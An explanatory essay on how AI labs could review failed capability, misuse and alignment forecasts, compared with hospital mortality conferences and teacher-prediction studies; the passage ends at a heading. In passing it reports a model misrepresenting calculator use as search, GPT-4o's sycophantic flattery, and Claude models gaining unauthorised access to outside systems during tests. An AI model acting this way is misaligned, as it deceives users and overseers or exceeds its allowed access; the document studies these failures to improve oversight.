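# Structured review of failed capability and risk forecasts inside AI labs

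## What a review of failed forecasts is

Before a company releases a large AI model, its staff predict what the model will be able to do (a capability forecast), how people will abuse it (a misuse forecast) and whether it will behave as its makers intend (an alignment forecast). These predictions help the company decide which tests to run, which safeguards to build and whether to release the model. Some forecasts turn out wrong. A review of failed forecasts is a regular, structured exercise in which staff compare what they expected with what happened, work out why the forecast was wrong and agree on what to change.

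A review of failed forecasts examines forecast misses. A forecast miss is either an outcome given a low probability in a recorded forecast or an important outcome that no forecast covered. Because people misremember what they used to expect, reviewers need a forecast register, a dated list of forecasts with their probabilities, owners and resolution rules. A resolution rule specifies in advance what evidence will settle the forecast and when.

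### Three forecasts that failed

The capability example comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In September 2023 it adopted a Responsible Scaling Policy, which required stricter safeguards once a model reached a set level of dangerous ability, such as helping to make biological weapons. This depended on staff being able to tell when a model had reached the level. In announcing the third version of the policy, Anthropic (2026) admitted that the levels had proved "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them did not show that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that stronger models were out before the results came in. The example is slightly awkward because the failed expectation was about how well anyone could measure a capability,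 and the announcement contains no earlier probability to check it against.

The clearest published case of a failed misuse forecast concerns GPT-3, which OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, opened to outside developers in June 2020. The company prepared above all for political disinformation. In *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), it reported that it had since stopped hundreds of actors who wanted to use the model for a much wider range of purposes, including spam for dubious medical products and the roleplaying of racist fantasies. The disinformation forecast was also wrong in its details. OpenAI had expected long misleading articles, so it capped the length of the model's output. A pilot study then showed that the cap had little effect on rule-breaking, and staff came to think that short posts could be the greater danger.

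The alignment example has numbers. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took real conversations with an older OpenAI model, removed the last reply and had a newer model write it instead. They counted the misbehaviour in the new replies and used the count as a forecast for the newer model in public use. One of the 20 behaviours they tracked for GPT-5.4 was "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while presenting the action as a search. They forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns of conversation. The rate in real use was 35.2, about 21 times higher. (The researchers froze their forecasts before they looked at the real rates, but they had updated their method after the model's release, so this was a blind forecast and not strictly an advance one.)

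### What a review may find

A forecast can miss even if nobody forecast badly. Reviewers can reach four different findings, and more than one may apply to the same episode.

The simplest case is a bad forecast, meaning one that came from faulty reasoning, data or method. Calculator hacking is an example. Williams and colleagues traced the error by having GPT-5.4 redo conversations from its own public release, which removed any difference in what users were asking. Most of the largest errors remained, so the cause was the simulated environment, which did not match the real one closely enough. They calculated that their worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5 with a perfect match. A forecast can be bad in this sense even if nobody was careless. Here the simulation was poor, and engineers can improve it.

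Sometimes, though, a forecast is reasonable and an unlikely event happens anyway. Suppose a lab correctly gives each of twenty unrelated events a 5% chance. The chance that at least one of them happens is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%, so the lab would be wrong to abandon its method because of that one event. A single miss rarely shows whether 5% was the right number. A long run of forecasts can, because it shows the forecaster's calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. Events that a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 5% chance happen about one time in twenty, and scoring formulas can measure how close the match is.

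Sometimes the forecast was good but decision-makers did not act on it. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then running in ChatGPT, and the new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), some expert testers had said before the launch that the model "felt" slightly off. The company weighed this against good results on its standard tests and a small trial whose users liked the model, and launched the update. Within days it began withdrawing the update, and it later called the launch the wrong decision.

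The same launch also illustrates a forecast that nobody made. OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy, and nobody had the job of forecasting it before launch day. Staff had discussed the risk for a while, and researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance on the model, but none of that work had become part of the launch process. The company had also paid little attention to how many people were bringing ChatGPT their deeply personal problems.

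Sorting misses this way matters because each kind needs a different fix. A more realistic simulation will not help when managers hear a warning and overrule it, and paying closer attention to testers will not help if nobody has told them what to look for.

Hindsight bias and outcome bias make the sorting harder. Hindsight bias is the tendency to see an outcome as having been more predictable than it was. Outcome bias is the tendency to judge a decision by how it turned out instead of by what people knew when they made it. Both could distort the reading of the GPT-4o case above. In April, "slightly off" was a vague remark amid a lot of good news, and some of the testers were more concerned about tone and style. It sounds like a clear warning now that the update has been withdrawn. OpenAI's account doesn't include how often testers had said the same about updates that went well, and without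 that figure it is hard to know whether the testers forecast well or got lucky. The missing test is a stronger criticism, because it would have been a gap on launch day even if the update had caused no trouble.

### How it differs from an incident investigation

An incident investigation starts from harm. A typical example is Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), which explains how Claude models reached the internet during security tests and gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems, and what the company was changing.

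A forecast review mainly examines why an organisation expected a different result from the one it got. Anthropic began to address this question in a later assessment of its cybersecurity incidents. It wrote that its auditing before release "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". The company tried to reproduce the behaviour in simulations, searched the training process for a root cause without finding a single one, and discussed why it is so hard to build tests that predict real-world behaviour. Axios (2026), in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, reported that the company had also raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", citing the incidents. People reviewing that forecast would want to know what evidence the old rating rested on and which events would have counted against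 it. The second question is difficult to answer for a phrase like "very low", since an unlikely event can happen without proving the phrase wrong.

Forecast reviews also cover misses that hurt no one, which an incident investigator would have no reason to examine. One kind is the false alarm, a predicted danger that fails to arrive but can still lead to burdensome precautions. OpenAI's cap on output length, for example, restricted every developer and prevented little. Another kind is the harmless surprise. OpenAI limited how fast customers could send requests in order to curb spam, and found that the limits also helped customers control their spending. That miss was trivial, but it came from not knowing how customers used the product, and the same ignorance could produce a worse one. Including such cases also avoids a biased sample, because a lab that reviews only the harms it failed to predict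 will always conclude that it should have worried more and never learn where it worries too much.

### The hospital precedent

Hospitals have held similar reviews for about a century. In morbidity and mortality conferences (mortality conferences for short), clinicians meet regularly to review deaths and complications. *Informing best practice for conducting morbidity and mortality reviews* (Joseph, Garrubba and Melder, 2017) describes these conferences as a form of peer review meant to teach clinicians and improve care.

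This kind of review is usually traced to Ernest Amory Codman, a surgeon at Massachusetts General Hospital in the early twentieth century. Codman thought that every hospital should follow each patient long enough to learn whether the treatment had worked, and then ask, "If not, why not?" (quoted by the Society of Hospital Medicine). He recorded each patient's history and result on cards. In 1911 he opened his own 12-bed hospital to run on this principle. Russell (2025), in *The evolution of the surgery morbidity and mortality conference*, counts 337 patients there in a little over five years, and 123 adverse outcomes, all of which Codman published in 1918.

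Codman sorted his failures by cause, and his categories are still useful. They included lack of skill or knowledge, poor surgical judgment, poor diagnosis, and lack of care or equipment. According to Hektoen International (2024), he attributed missing equipment to the institution and readily described his own mistakes. He also had categories for the patient's "unconquerable disease" and for what he called the calamities of surgery, accidents over which the surgeon had no control. The calamities resemble reasonable forecasts that failed because an unlikely outcome occurred.

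In January 1915, Codman ended a public meeting on hospital efficiency by unveiling a cartoon that showed Boston's doctors getting rich from their patients' ignorance. The audience booed, many walked out, and the local medical society asked him to resign as chair of its surgical section. The American College of Surgeons soon issued national hospital standards. Liu (2005), in *Error in Medicine*, credits Codman's model with influencing them, while Russell points out that they omitted what Codman cared about most, the analysis of outcomes and the identification of avoidable errors.

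Russell also argues that the conference proper began with the Anesthesia Mortality Committee, which the Philadelphia County Medical Society set up in 1935 under the anaesthetist Henry Ruth. Members discussed deaths connected with anaesthesia and, according to Liu, deliberately chose cases in which they suspected an error. The anaesthetist who had treated the patient presented the case voluntarily, and surgeons could come and comment. Some people still feared that the audience would think badly of them. Ruth, Haugen and Grove (1947) published the group's results in *Anesthesia Study Commission; findings of 11 years' activity*. Russell sees the discussion among peers as the difference from Codman, who had judged his own hospital alone and then addressed the general public.

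By 1983 the body that accredits specialist medical training in the United States had made the morbidity and mortality conference a requirement. The rule led programmes to hold the meetings but had less effect on what people said in them. Liu cites a survey of 295 directors of internal medicine programmes in which 90% reported holding a conference or an equivalent, but fewer than one in eight of the cases presented involved a suspected error. *The Morbidity and Mortality Conference*, a recent article on the practice, finds no definitive evidence that the meetings improve care.

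### The school precedent

Clinicians at a mortality conference seldom have a forecast of the patient's chance of survival that was written down before the death, so they reconstruct what they expected. *Evolving from Morbidity and Mortality to a Case-based Error Reduction Conference*, a guide for emergency medicine training programmes, lists haphazard data collection after the event and recall bias among the format's lasting weaknesses.

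In the United Kingdom, teachers predict each university applicant's final school exam grades, and universities use these forecasts to decide whom to offer a place. Months later the pupils take the exams, outside examiners mark them, and anyone with both sets of grades can see how accurate the teacher was. Researchers who study the accuracy of teachers' judgment set up the same comparison deliberately, by asking teachers to estimate how each pupil will do on a test, giving the pupils the test and comparing the estimates with the scores.

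The comparison can separate errors that seem similar. For example, one teacher predicting grades might rank the pupils correctly but predict every grade one too high, while another might get the class average right but mix up which pupils do well. Williams and colleagues make a similar distinction for AI models by checking separately whether a forecast got the direction of a change right and how close it came to the actual rate.

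Neither precedent involves AI, so applying lessons from a hospital ward or a classroom to an AI lab is an inference. Surgeons repeat the same operations many times, and teachers get a new class every year. A lab makes forecasts about only a handful of models, each different from the last, and often judges its own forecasts.

### What labs are known to do

No AI lab appears to have published a description of a regular review of failed forecasts that covers capability, misuse and alignment. Labs may well hold such reviews in private. In 2022 OpenAI listed "detailed retrospective reviews" of safety incidents and major deployments among its practices, but did not explain how they worked.

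OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes the closest documented practice to such a review, which is the last step of its simulation method. After a release, staff run the same measurements on real conversations and check the forecasts against them. They also look for any important misbehaviour that was missing from their list. Williams and colleagues registered a forecast that no new kind of misaligned behaviour would turn up in more than about 0.003% of ChatGPT traffic. According to the paper, OpenAI has begun to use the method in its safety work before releases. The method cannot be expected to measure behaviour rarer than one message in 200,000, and it does not affect whether managers listen to the forecasts.

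Anthropic has reviewed its own record more than once, but less regularly. In October 2024 it checked how well it had followed its own scaling policy. Its policy page still lists the results (Anthropic, 2026), including an admission that the company could not confidently predict how much safety margin its tests left as models grew. The February 2026 announcement was closer to a forecast review. In it, the company went through its hopes from 2023 and named those that had failed, but it did this only once, after two and a half years.

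Anthropic also keeps a public log of progress on its safety goals, which records, for instance, that a promised report on data retention reached the company's leadership on March 29, 2026. These goals describe what the company means to do, not what it expects to happen, so a lab could meet all of its goals and still be wrong about its models. Outside reviewers have so far tested current reasoning rather than failed forecasts. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's argument that its models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automating research and development, before events had much chance to prove the argument right or wrong.

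## Whether clinical mortality conferences improve care

Hospitals adopted the mortality conference, which an AI lab might copy, long before anyone tested its effect on patients. Researchers have since evaluated the conferences mainly in four ways: asking participants for their opinions, testing what they learned, counting the changes hospitals made afterwards, and measuring patient outcomes. A good result on one measure does not guarantee a good result on the next, since doctors may enjoy a conference but learn nothing from it, and hospitals may change their procedures without improving patient outcomes.

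Most of the research measures opinions. *Measuring What Matters at Morbidity and Mortality Conferences* (Verhagen, de Vos and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 43 articles that evaluated the conferences or a change to them, and 29 relied on surveys. It also identified a fifth kind of evidence, beyond the four above, which concerns only features of the meeting itself. *Improving the quality of surgical morbidity and mortality conference* (Dermody, Thorne and Morrison, 2025) is a recent example. It compares scores for presentations at an American teaching hospital, on eight points, before and after the introduction of a standard template. Clearer presentations are worth having, but the scores don't measure whether later patients received better care.

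### Opinions and knowledge

In *Systematic review of Morbidity and Mortality meeting standardisation*, Steel, Janda and colleagues (2024) examined whether a standard structure makes the meetings better at teaching staff, improving systems and building a culture of safety. They screened 824 records from three databases and kept 16 studies, ten of them American. Thirteen were surveys of people who ran or attended the meetings. Respondents tended to associate clear procedures, support from leaders and administrative help with meetings that met their goals. Several studies also described a conflict between teaching junior doctors and improving the hospital. Steel and colleagues concluded that there was too little evidence to say what best practice is.

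Steel and colleagues were asking about process, so they deliberately left out studies of clinical outcomes. Their review is therefore not evidence that nobody has measured patients' outcomes. They also did not rate the quality of the 16 studies, so a careless survey counted as much as a careful one.

Surgeons in Canada reviewed 21 papers on ways to improve surgical conferences and found that most researchers had used questionnaires in which attendees rated their own learning or satisfaction. Several of these studies had no earlier questionnaire for comparison. A few researchers tested learning directly. In one study, attendees did better on multiple-choice questions about the conference when presenters followed a fixed order of situation, background, assessment and recommendation. In another, researchers randomly assigned doctors to attend in person or by video and found no significant difference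 in what they learned.

A quiz on the case just presented mainly shows that people were listening. It is harder to tell whether they will treat the next patient differently, and the more rigorous studies do little to answer this. Another group of reviewers accepted only studies with a control group, found 19, and could not identify consistent effects on education. They suspected that the studies used methods poorly suited to studying how people learn.

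### Changes made afterwards

The same 19 studies were more encouraging about what hospitals did after the meetings. Hospitals that updated the conference's objectives, standardised parts of it or attached it to a formal quality committee tended to make more improvements. So a conference can lead to changes, at least when someone outside it is responsible for receiving its recommendations.

The usual output may still be modest. In a survey of 44 academic neurology departments in the United States, 14% had produced no written guidelines or protocols from their conferences in two years, 45% had produced one or two, and only 5% had produced more than five. Most of the departments met quarterly, so one or two protocols would have come from about eight meetings. That isn't necessarily a poor return, since a single good protocol could prevent many deaths. A higher count wouldn't necessarily be better,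 because bad protocols could waste everybody's time.

### Patients' outcomes

Joseph and colleagues drew the most optimistic conclusion, that the reviews decrease gross mortality, which is the overall death rate before adjusting for how ill the patients were. That is a strong claim for the evidence they had. They searched one medical database and Google, and one person screened the database results. Of the 31 documents they included, five dealt with mortality. In one of those five, the benefit they describe is better record-keeping, because a structured form captured more deaths and complications than the usual conference did. They acknowledged that the evidence of improvement in poorly performing hospitals was observational.

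Another of the five came from a group of surgeons who had built an unusually thorough system for analyzing surgical errors. *A morbidity and mortality conference-based classification system for adverse events* (Antonacci, Lam and Lavarias, 2008) used five years of conference data to sort the errors into types. The group's second paper, in 2009, described report cards that showed individual surgeons and their department heads what had contributed to each surgeon's bad outcomes. Age-adjusted mortality fell, but the group had no comparison with the period before the report cards and ran the cards and the conference together, so it is impossible to say how much either contributed. Some of the surgeons who received the cards objected to them.

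Other departments have compared their results with the published literature. *Optimizing patient outcome in intracranial tumor surgery*, a neurosurgery department's report on its own results, gives a death rate of 0.8%, compared with 1.1% to 16% in earlier studies, and attributes part of the difference to the department's review meetings. The meetings may have helped, but such a wide range suggests that the earlier studies covered very different patients, and a department with healthier patients would have a comparatively low death rate even without review meetings.

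#### What before-and-after comparisons cannot show

Much of the favourable evidence comes from before-and-after comparisons, in which a hospital starts or changes its reviews and then checks whether fewer patients die. This method cannot separate the effect of the reviews from the effects of other changes, such as new drugs, new staff or a different mix of patients. It also fails when the reviews alter how staff record events. A better form can make a hospital look more dangerous because staff now write down complications they used to leave out.

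A less obvious problem is regression to the mean, the tendency of ordinary results to follow extreme ones. If 100 equally good hospitals each treat 200 patients a year, and each patient has a 40% risk of dying, the ten hospitals with the highest death rates will average about 46% by chance alone. If reviewers visit those ten, the average will probably fall back to about 40% the next year, even if their visits have no effect. Hospitals often start reviews because their results look bad, so many of the comparisons have this problem.

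Results also vary widely from place to place. *Prospective study to explore changes in quality of care and perinatal outcomes*, a study of death audits in Uganda, cites a five-year study of 54 South African health facilities that began to audit deaths of babies around the time of birth. Mortality fell in 30% of the facilities and rose in 35%. Where it rose, researchers pointed to problems such as a shortage of nurses and a failure to notice babies in distress. Audits alone cannot fix a shortage of nurses. The Ugandan study also cites a meta-analysis, a statistical combination of several studies, in which such audits reduced deaths by 30% in poorer settings. The South African results would look similarly favorable if only the successful facilities were counted.

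Medicine has other examples of promising before-and-after results that a stronger test did not support. Many hospitals use warning systems and emergency teams to catch children whose condition is getting worse. *Validity and effectiveness of paediatric early warning systems* covers two uncontrolled before-and-after studies in which deaths fell significantly, in one case by 35% across the hospital. Researchers who randomly assigned one such system to 10 hospitals and compared them with 11 others found no difference in deaths, although their estimate was imprecise.

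#### The German trial

The strongest test of death reviews in adult patients comes from Germany. Initiative Qualitätsmedizin, a network of more than 400 hospitals, has organised peer reviews since 2009. Doctors and nurses from other hospitals visit, go through the records of patients who died and agree on improvements with the local staff. Observational studies had linked these visits to falling death rates, and Joseph and colleagues based their hopeful conclusion partly on one of those studies.

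Schmitt, Roessler and colleagues (2022), in *Effect of clinical peer review on mortality in patients*, tested peer review visits in a randomised trial, focusing on patients who had spent more than 24 hours on a ventilator. They chose the 60 hospitals with the highest death rates in this group from those that agreed to take part, and randomly assigned half of them to receive a review. Each visiting team read the charts of 12 to 16 patients. The teams favoured deaths that had seemed relatively unlikely, such as those of younger patients, so the cases are rather similar to forecast misses.

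The reviews had no detectable effect on deaths. The death rate went from 40.6% in the year before to 41.8% in the year after in the reviewed hospitals, and from 41.9% to 42.1% in the others. Schmitt and colleagues again found no significant difference between the groups after adjusting for age and sex. The most favourable end of their 95% confidence interval corresponds to a relative fall in mortality of about 4%, so a large benefit in the first year is unlikely.

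The trial is especially useful because the researchers also examined what the hospitals did and thought. Of the 26 reviewed hospitals that answered a survey, 19 reported better structures or procedures. The hospitals had carried out, or were about to carry out, 81 of the visiting teams' 132 recommendations. Schmitt and colleagues also asked four clinical experts to rate the recommendations, and the experts considered about two-thirds of those 81 likely or almost surely irrelevant to whether patients on ventilators died. Without these ratings, the survey and the number of recommendations adopted would have suggested that the programme was a success. The most common changes were improvements to documentation, all of which the experts rated as irrelevant in this sense. They thought changes to ventilation and resuscitation protocols were likely to matter.

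The result supports only limited conclusions. Outside visitors reviewed each hospital once, whereas a mortality conference is a regular meeting of the hospital's own staff. Too few of the deaths may have been preventable for any review to make a difference. Seven of the 20 control hospitals that answered the survey had their ventilation care reviewed before the trial, which could have narrowed the gap between the groups. The researchers measured no patient outcome except death, so the improved documentation may have had benefits they could not detect.

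Schmitt and colleagues suspected that regression to the mean explained the earlier, more favorable results. G-BA's *IMPRESS Ergebnisbericht* (2020), the official report from the German health committee that funded the trial, adds self-selection as a possible explanation, since hospitals that volunteer for a review may be the ones already trying to improve. The trial does not show which explanation is right. Death rates in the control hospitals barely changed, so they showed no sign of regression to the mean during the trial.

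#### Reviews combined with training

Reviews of deaths in maternity care have a better record. *Reviewing deaths to prevent mothers and children from dying in the future* is a systematic review from Cochrane, an international network that assesses health research. The search, which ran to January 2019, found two controlled studies, both randomised trials.

Dumont, Fournier and colleagues (2013), in *Quality of care, risk management, and technology in obstetrics*, ran a trial in Senegal and Mali, where many mothers were dying. The programme trained the leaders of hospital maternity teams in emergency care, including one day on how to review a mother's death. Back at their hospitals, the leaders set up committees with members from several professions and held monthly reviews with help from outside experts. The odds of a mother dying in hospital fell by about 15% compared with hospitals outside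 the programme, and the odds of a newborn dying in its first 24 hours fell by about 26%. The programme probably made little or no difference to stillbirths.

The other trial comes closest to a randomised test of mortality conferences themselves. *Multifaceted intervention to improve obstetric practices* (2017) reports a trial that randomly divided 95 French maternity units into two groups between 2008 and 2010. Units in one group received a visit about national guidelines and then held a series of conferences on babies who had died or become seriously ill. The odds that a baby would suffer serious illness linked to poor care were about 38% lower in these units. The intervention may have had little or no effect on deaths, which were already so rare in French hospitals that a reduction would have been hard to detect.

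These benefits to patients are real, but neither trial can show that the meetings produced them, because each combined reviews with training or guidance. The training might have worked by itself. Cochrane's reviewers warn that reviews alone may not achieve what the West African programme did. The French researchers tested one component separately by giving half of the conference units a psychologist's help during meetings, but this help made no difference. A trial in Quebec has the same limitation because it combined reviews of caesarean births with the introduction of best practices. Hospitals that did both had fewer caesareans and fewer sick newborns, according to Contemporary OB/GYN's *Multifaceted intervention reduces cesareans and neonatal morbidity*.

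### Two better-tested relatives

Audit and feedback resembles a mortality conference but starts from measurement instead of one patient's story. Someone measures how often clinicians follow a standard, such as prescribing the recommended drug, and reports the results to them. Researchers have tested this far more often than they have tested conferences. *Audit and feedback*, the latest Cochrane review, by Ivers, Yogasingam and colleagues, included 292 randomised trials.

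Feedback typically has a small effect. In the trials that compared it with no feedback, the median improvement was 2.7 percentage points, enough to raise clinicians' adherence to a standard from 60% to about 63%. When Ivers and colleagues gave more weight to larger trials, the average rose to 6.2 points. A quarter of the measured results showed no improvement or a decline. The median has shrunk as the evidence has grown. It was 7 points in the 2003 version of the review, according to *Growing Literature, Stagnant Science*, and 4.3 points in a later version with 140 trials. All of these figures measure what clinicians did, not whether their patients got better.

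Ivers and colleagues found that feedback had larger effects when clinicians had more room to improve, received figures about their own work instead of their team's, and could compare themselves with the best performers. Comparison with the average of all their peers had no significant advantage. Effects were also larger when the feedback involved a respected colleague they already knew and came with a specific plan for improvement. Most of these findings rest on comparisons between different trials, so they are less secure than the overall effect, and one similar finding has already reversed. *Repeated analyses of national clinical audit reports demonstrate improvements in feedback methods* lists repeated feedback among the factors associated with larger effects in the 140-trial version of the review, but in the latest version it was associated with smaller ones.

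Debriefs have much larger measured effects. In a debrief, or after-action review, people discuss a task they have just finished and what they will do differently next time. *Do Team and Individual Debriefs Enhance Performance?* (Tannenbaum and Cerasoli, 2013) combined 46 samples totaling 2,136 participants. Debriefs improved performance by an average of 0.67 standard deviations, enough to move an average performer to about the 75th percentile of those who had no debrief. The effect was similar for teams and individuals, for medical and other work, and for simulated and real settings. It was larger when the debrief matched what was measured, as when a team discussed its teamwork and researchers then measured the team's performance. A meta-analysis of 61 studies by Keiser and Arthur (2021) found an average effect of 0.79 standard deviations.

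These figures for debriefs may not apply to mortality conferences, although both involve discussing what went wrong. A team that debriefs after a practice emergency can try a similar one while the discussion is fresh and find out whether it has improved. Someone who hears about a rare complication at a conference may not see another for years, and many people in the audience had nothing to do with the original case.

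### What a lab can expect from a meeting alone

None of these studies looked at an AI lab, so applying their findings to one is an inference. If the comparison holds, a lab that only adds a monthly review of its failed forecasts can expect staff to find the meetings worthwhile and carry out many of the improvements they list, but it has no good reason to assume that its forecasts will become more accurate. The maternity trials suggest that reviews can be part of an effective programme, and the German trial shows that a well-organised review can lead staff to make changes that don't affect the result they care about.

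The lab equivalent of better documentation would be a clearer template for the system card, the document in which a lab reports its tests of a model at release. A clearer template could be a good idea without improving the next forecast. Like the German researchers, reviewers could ask people outside the meeting to rate each proposed change. The raters would judge whether the change would have made the failed forecast more accurate. The German researchers used their ratings to interpret their results, but a lab could collect ratings before the work starts and drop the changes that seem irrelevant.

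Labs would also find it hard to tell whether the meetings were working. Schmitt and colleagues needed about 25,000 patients to rule out a large benefit, while a lab releases only a few major models a year. If a lab reviews its worst forecast from one release, the same kind of forecast will probably be better for the next release even if the review was useless, for the same reason that the worst ten hospitals in the example above improved. Managers could easily credit the review for that improvement.

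A lab that makes many small forecasts could run a fairer test of whether reviews help. OpenAI's simulation method, for instance, produced forecasts for 20 behaviours of a single model. Staff could take the ten least accurate forecasts, choose five at random for a full review and compare the errors in both groups at the next release. This would give the lab a comparison group, which most hospitals that hold mortality conferences have never had. But the groups would be very small, and a fix found in one review might also improve the forecasts that weren't reviewed.

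## What makes teachers' forecasts of pupils more accurate

Researchers can check teachers' forecasts against test scores within days, so they can directly study what makes forecasters more accurate, which was not possible in the hospital studies. The results suggest that teachers forecast better when they have better evidence of what their pupils can do. Telling teachers how far off their forecasts were has helped less than one might expect, although few researchers have tested this by itself.

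### Measuring accuracy

Most researchers measure accuracy by correlation, a number from −1 to 1 that shows how closely predicted and actual scores rise and fall together. A high correlation can hide steady over-prediction, because adding the same number of marks to every forecast leaves it unchanged. Take five invented pupils who sit a 100-mark test, and two teachers who predicted their scores:

| Pupil | Actual score | Teacher A's forecast | Teacher B's forecast |
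|---|---|---|---|
| Amir | 40 | 55 | 50 |
| Beth | 50 | 65 | 40 |
| Carl | 60 | 75 | 60 |
| Dina | 70 | 85 | 80 |
| Ewan | 80 | 95 | 70 |

Teacher A's forecasts have a perfect correlation of 1, but every one is 15 marks too high. If the pass mark is 55, Teacher A expects the whole class to pass, but Amir and Beth fail. Teacher B wrongly puts Amir ahead of Beth and Dina ahead of Ewan, so the correlation falls to 0.8. But Teacher B's forecasts miss by only 8 marks on average, and they correctly show Amir and Beth failing. They have no overall bias, because the forecasts that are too high cancel out the ones that are too low.

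Forecasting the class average of 60 for every pupil would miss by only 12 marks on average, which is better than Teacher A. But it would be useless for deciding which pupils need the most help, and A's ranking is perfect for that. Anyone who notices that A forecasts too high can subtract 15 marks next time, provided the habit is steady, but B has to learn more about the pupils.

Correlations can also mislead when researchers pool several classes. Suppose one teacher has 25 strong pupils, another has 25 weak ones, and both teachers know it. The correlation across all 50 pupils could be high even if neither teacher can tell which pupils in their own class are stronger. Thiede, Brendefur and colleagues (2015), in *Can Teachers Accurately Predict Student Performance?*, therefore calculated accuracy separately for each teacher. An AI lab could make the same mistake by pooling forecasts about common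 and rare behaviours. A forecaster who knew only that models are often wordy and seldom sabotage anything would get a high correlation without knowing how either behaviour would change in the next model.

### How accurate teachers are

Südkamp, Kaiser and Möller combined 75 studies in a 2012 meta-analysis and found an average correlation of 0.63 between teachers' judgments and pupils' results, with a median of 0.53. Thiede and colleagues point out that the correlations were as low as −0.03, which is no better than guessing, and as high as 0.80. They also cite an older study in which 32 teachers all predicted fifth-grade maths results, and the correlations for individual teachers ranged from about 0.05 to 0.90.

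*Teachers’ judgment accuracy* (Kaufmann, 2024) combined 122 studies covering about 86,000 pupils. The average correlation between teachers' judgments and pupils' test results was 0.58, or 0.65 after a correction for unreliable tests and judgments. Chance and unreliable measurement explained only about a tenth of the variation between studies. The school subject doesn't seem to be among the other causes, since teachers were about equally accurate in maths and language.

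According to Kaufmann, Südkamp and colleagues found that teachers were more accurate under two conditions. One was when they knew which test the pupils would take, and the other was when researchers asked a very specific question, such as how many answers a pupil would get right, instead of asking for a general rating. These are comparisons between studies, which also differed in other respects. Still, people should be able to forecast results better for a test they have read than for one they have never seen.

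### Training that improved the evidence

The most successful training was about teaching maths rather than forecasting. Thiede and colleagues studied Developing Mathematical Thinking, a programme in which primary school maths teachers learn to let pupils solve a problem in their own way, ask them to explain their methods and use their mistakes in class discussion. A teacher who hears a child explain a wrong method has better evidence of what pupils understand than one who assumes everybody has understood because nobody raises a hand.

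In the 2015 experiment, the researchers randomly chose four of eight schools in an Idaho district to receive the programme, with 32 teachers in each group. Coaches visited the classrooms, and teachers met six to eight times to plan their maths units and review the results afterwards. In April every teacher read two five-question tests, one on calculation and one on concepts, and predicted how many questions each pupil would answer correctly. Teachers in the programme ranked their pupils more accurately. The programme accounted for about 11% of the differences in accuracy between teachers, a moderate effect.

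Both groups were far better at forecasting calculation than conceptual understanding, where their accuracy was low. The trained teachers made better forecasts, but their pupils did not score significantly higher on the tests. The p-value of 0.008 also makes the result look more certain than it is, because the researchers randomised schools but analysed teachers as if each were independent. Teachers in the same school share a head, a coach and a neighbourhood.

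*Improving the Accuracy of Teachers' Judgments of Student Learning* (Thiede, Brendefur and colleagues, 2018) reports a follow-up study over three school years. It compared training in formative assessment (checking pupils' understanding during teaching), training in the style of maths teaching described above, both together, and neither. Teachers whose training concentrated on maths teaching judged their pupils most accurately. This is slightly surprising, because formative assessment sounds more like forecasting practice.

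The plan for the research grant that funded this work, IES's *Improving Teachers' Monitoring of Learning* (2012), called for about 288 teachers in 24 schools, with a new group of schools each year. It also included an option much closer to a forecast review, in which teachers would practise predicting their pupils' results and researchers would tell them how accurate they had been. The researchers intended to keep this practice only if it improved accuracy. Comparing the four groups in the 2018 study cannot show whether the practice improved accuracy.

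### Useful and misleading evidence

In 2024, researchers in the Netherlands tested the effect of evidence more directly by asking 33 secondary school teachers to estimate how many points out of eight a pupil had earned on a question about a short text. For each estimate, the teachers saw four facts about a real but anonymous pupil. Some facts predicted the score fairly well, such as how many boxes the pupil had filled in correctly on a practice diagram of the same text. The pupil's overall grade in Dutch, effort in class, extraversion and interest in the topic sounded relevant but predicted little.

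Teachers' forecasts were about two points closer to the true score when they saw only useful facts than when they saw only misleading ones. With two facts of each kind, their forecasts were about a quarter of a point less accurate than with useful facts alone. This may be because the misleading facts distracted them or because they had two useful facts instead of four, and the experiment cannot separate the two explanations.

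The researchers then told the teachers which facts predicted the scores and asked them to ignore the rest. Some were surprised, particularly about interest, which six of the 33 had ranked as the best predictor. Afterwards the teachers reported relying more on the useful facts and much less on the others, but their estimates were not significantly more accurate. They may have had little room to improve, because their estimates before the training were off by only about 15% of the scale.

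After the training, teachers' ratings of how sure they were of each estimate did match the size of their errors more closely. The researchers call this match calibration, which is closely related to the calibration of forecasters who state probabilities. The improvement was small, and ordinary practice might have produced it, because every teacher took the training before the last round and the same three pupils appeared in all four rounds under different labels.

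Earlier experiments gave conflicting results on whether forecasters should see only test results. Oudman and colleagues found in 2018 that Dutch primary teachers forecast maths results better from anonymous practice answers than when they also knew whose answers they were. A later experiment with secondary teachers and reading found the opposite. Whether knowing the pupil helps may depend on how easily a teacher can interpret the answers.

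### Feedback without discussion

*Feedback on teachers' text assessment* describes the cleanest test of feedback alone. In Germany, 181 student teachers and 114 experienced teachers each rated ten texts by eighth-grade pupils. One group received no feedback. Another saw a chart after the fifth text comparing its average ratings with those of experts, and a third saw such a chart after each of the first five texts. On the last five texts, neither feedback group was more accurate than the group without feedback. Both found the task more interesting, so, as in the hospital studies, participants' favourable opinions did not mean they had improved.

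These teachers were grading finished work, and the researchers warn that the result does not apply to predictions of how pupils will do. The study could also easily have missed a small benefit, because they had planned it to detect a difference of 0.4 standard deviations and the differences they saw were about 0.15. Longer training courses, in which teachers compare their grades with expert grades dozens of times and discuss them, have raised accuracy. In one such course, teachers improved more when they also talked through the feedback with a mentor. But none of the courses had a comparison group that only practised grading, so some of the improvement may have come from grading many texts.

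### Knowing which forecasts are weak

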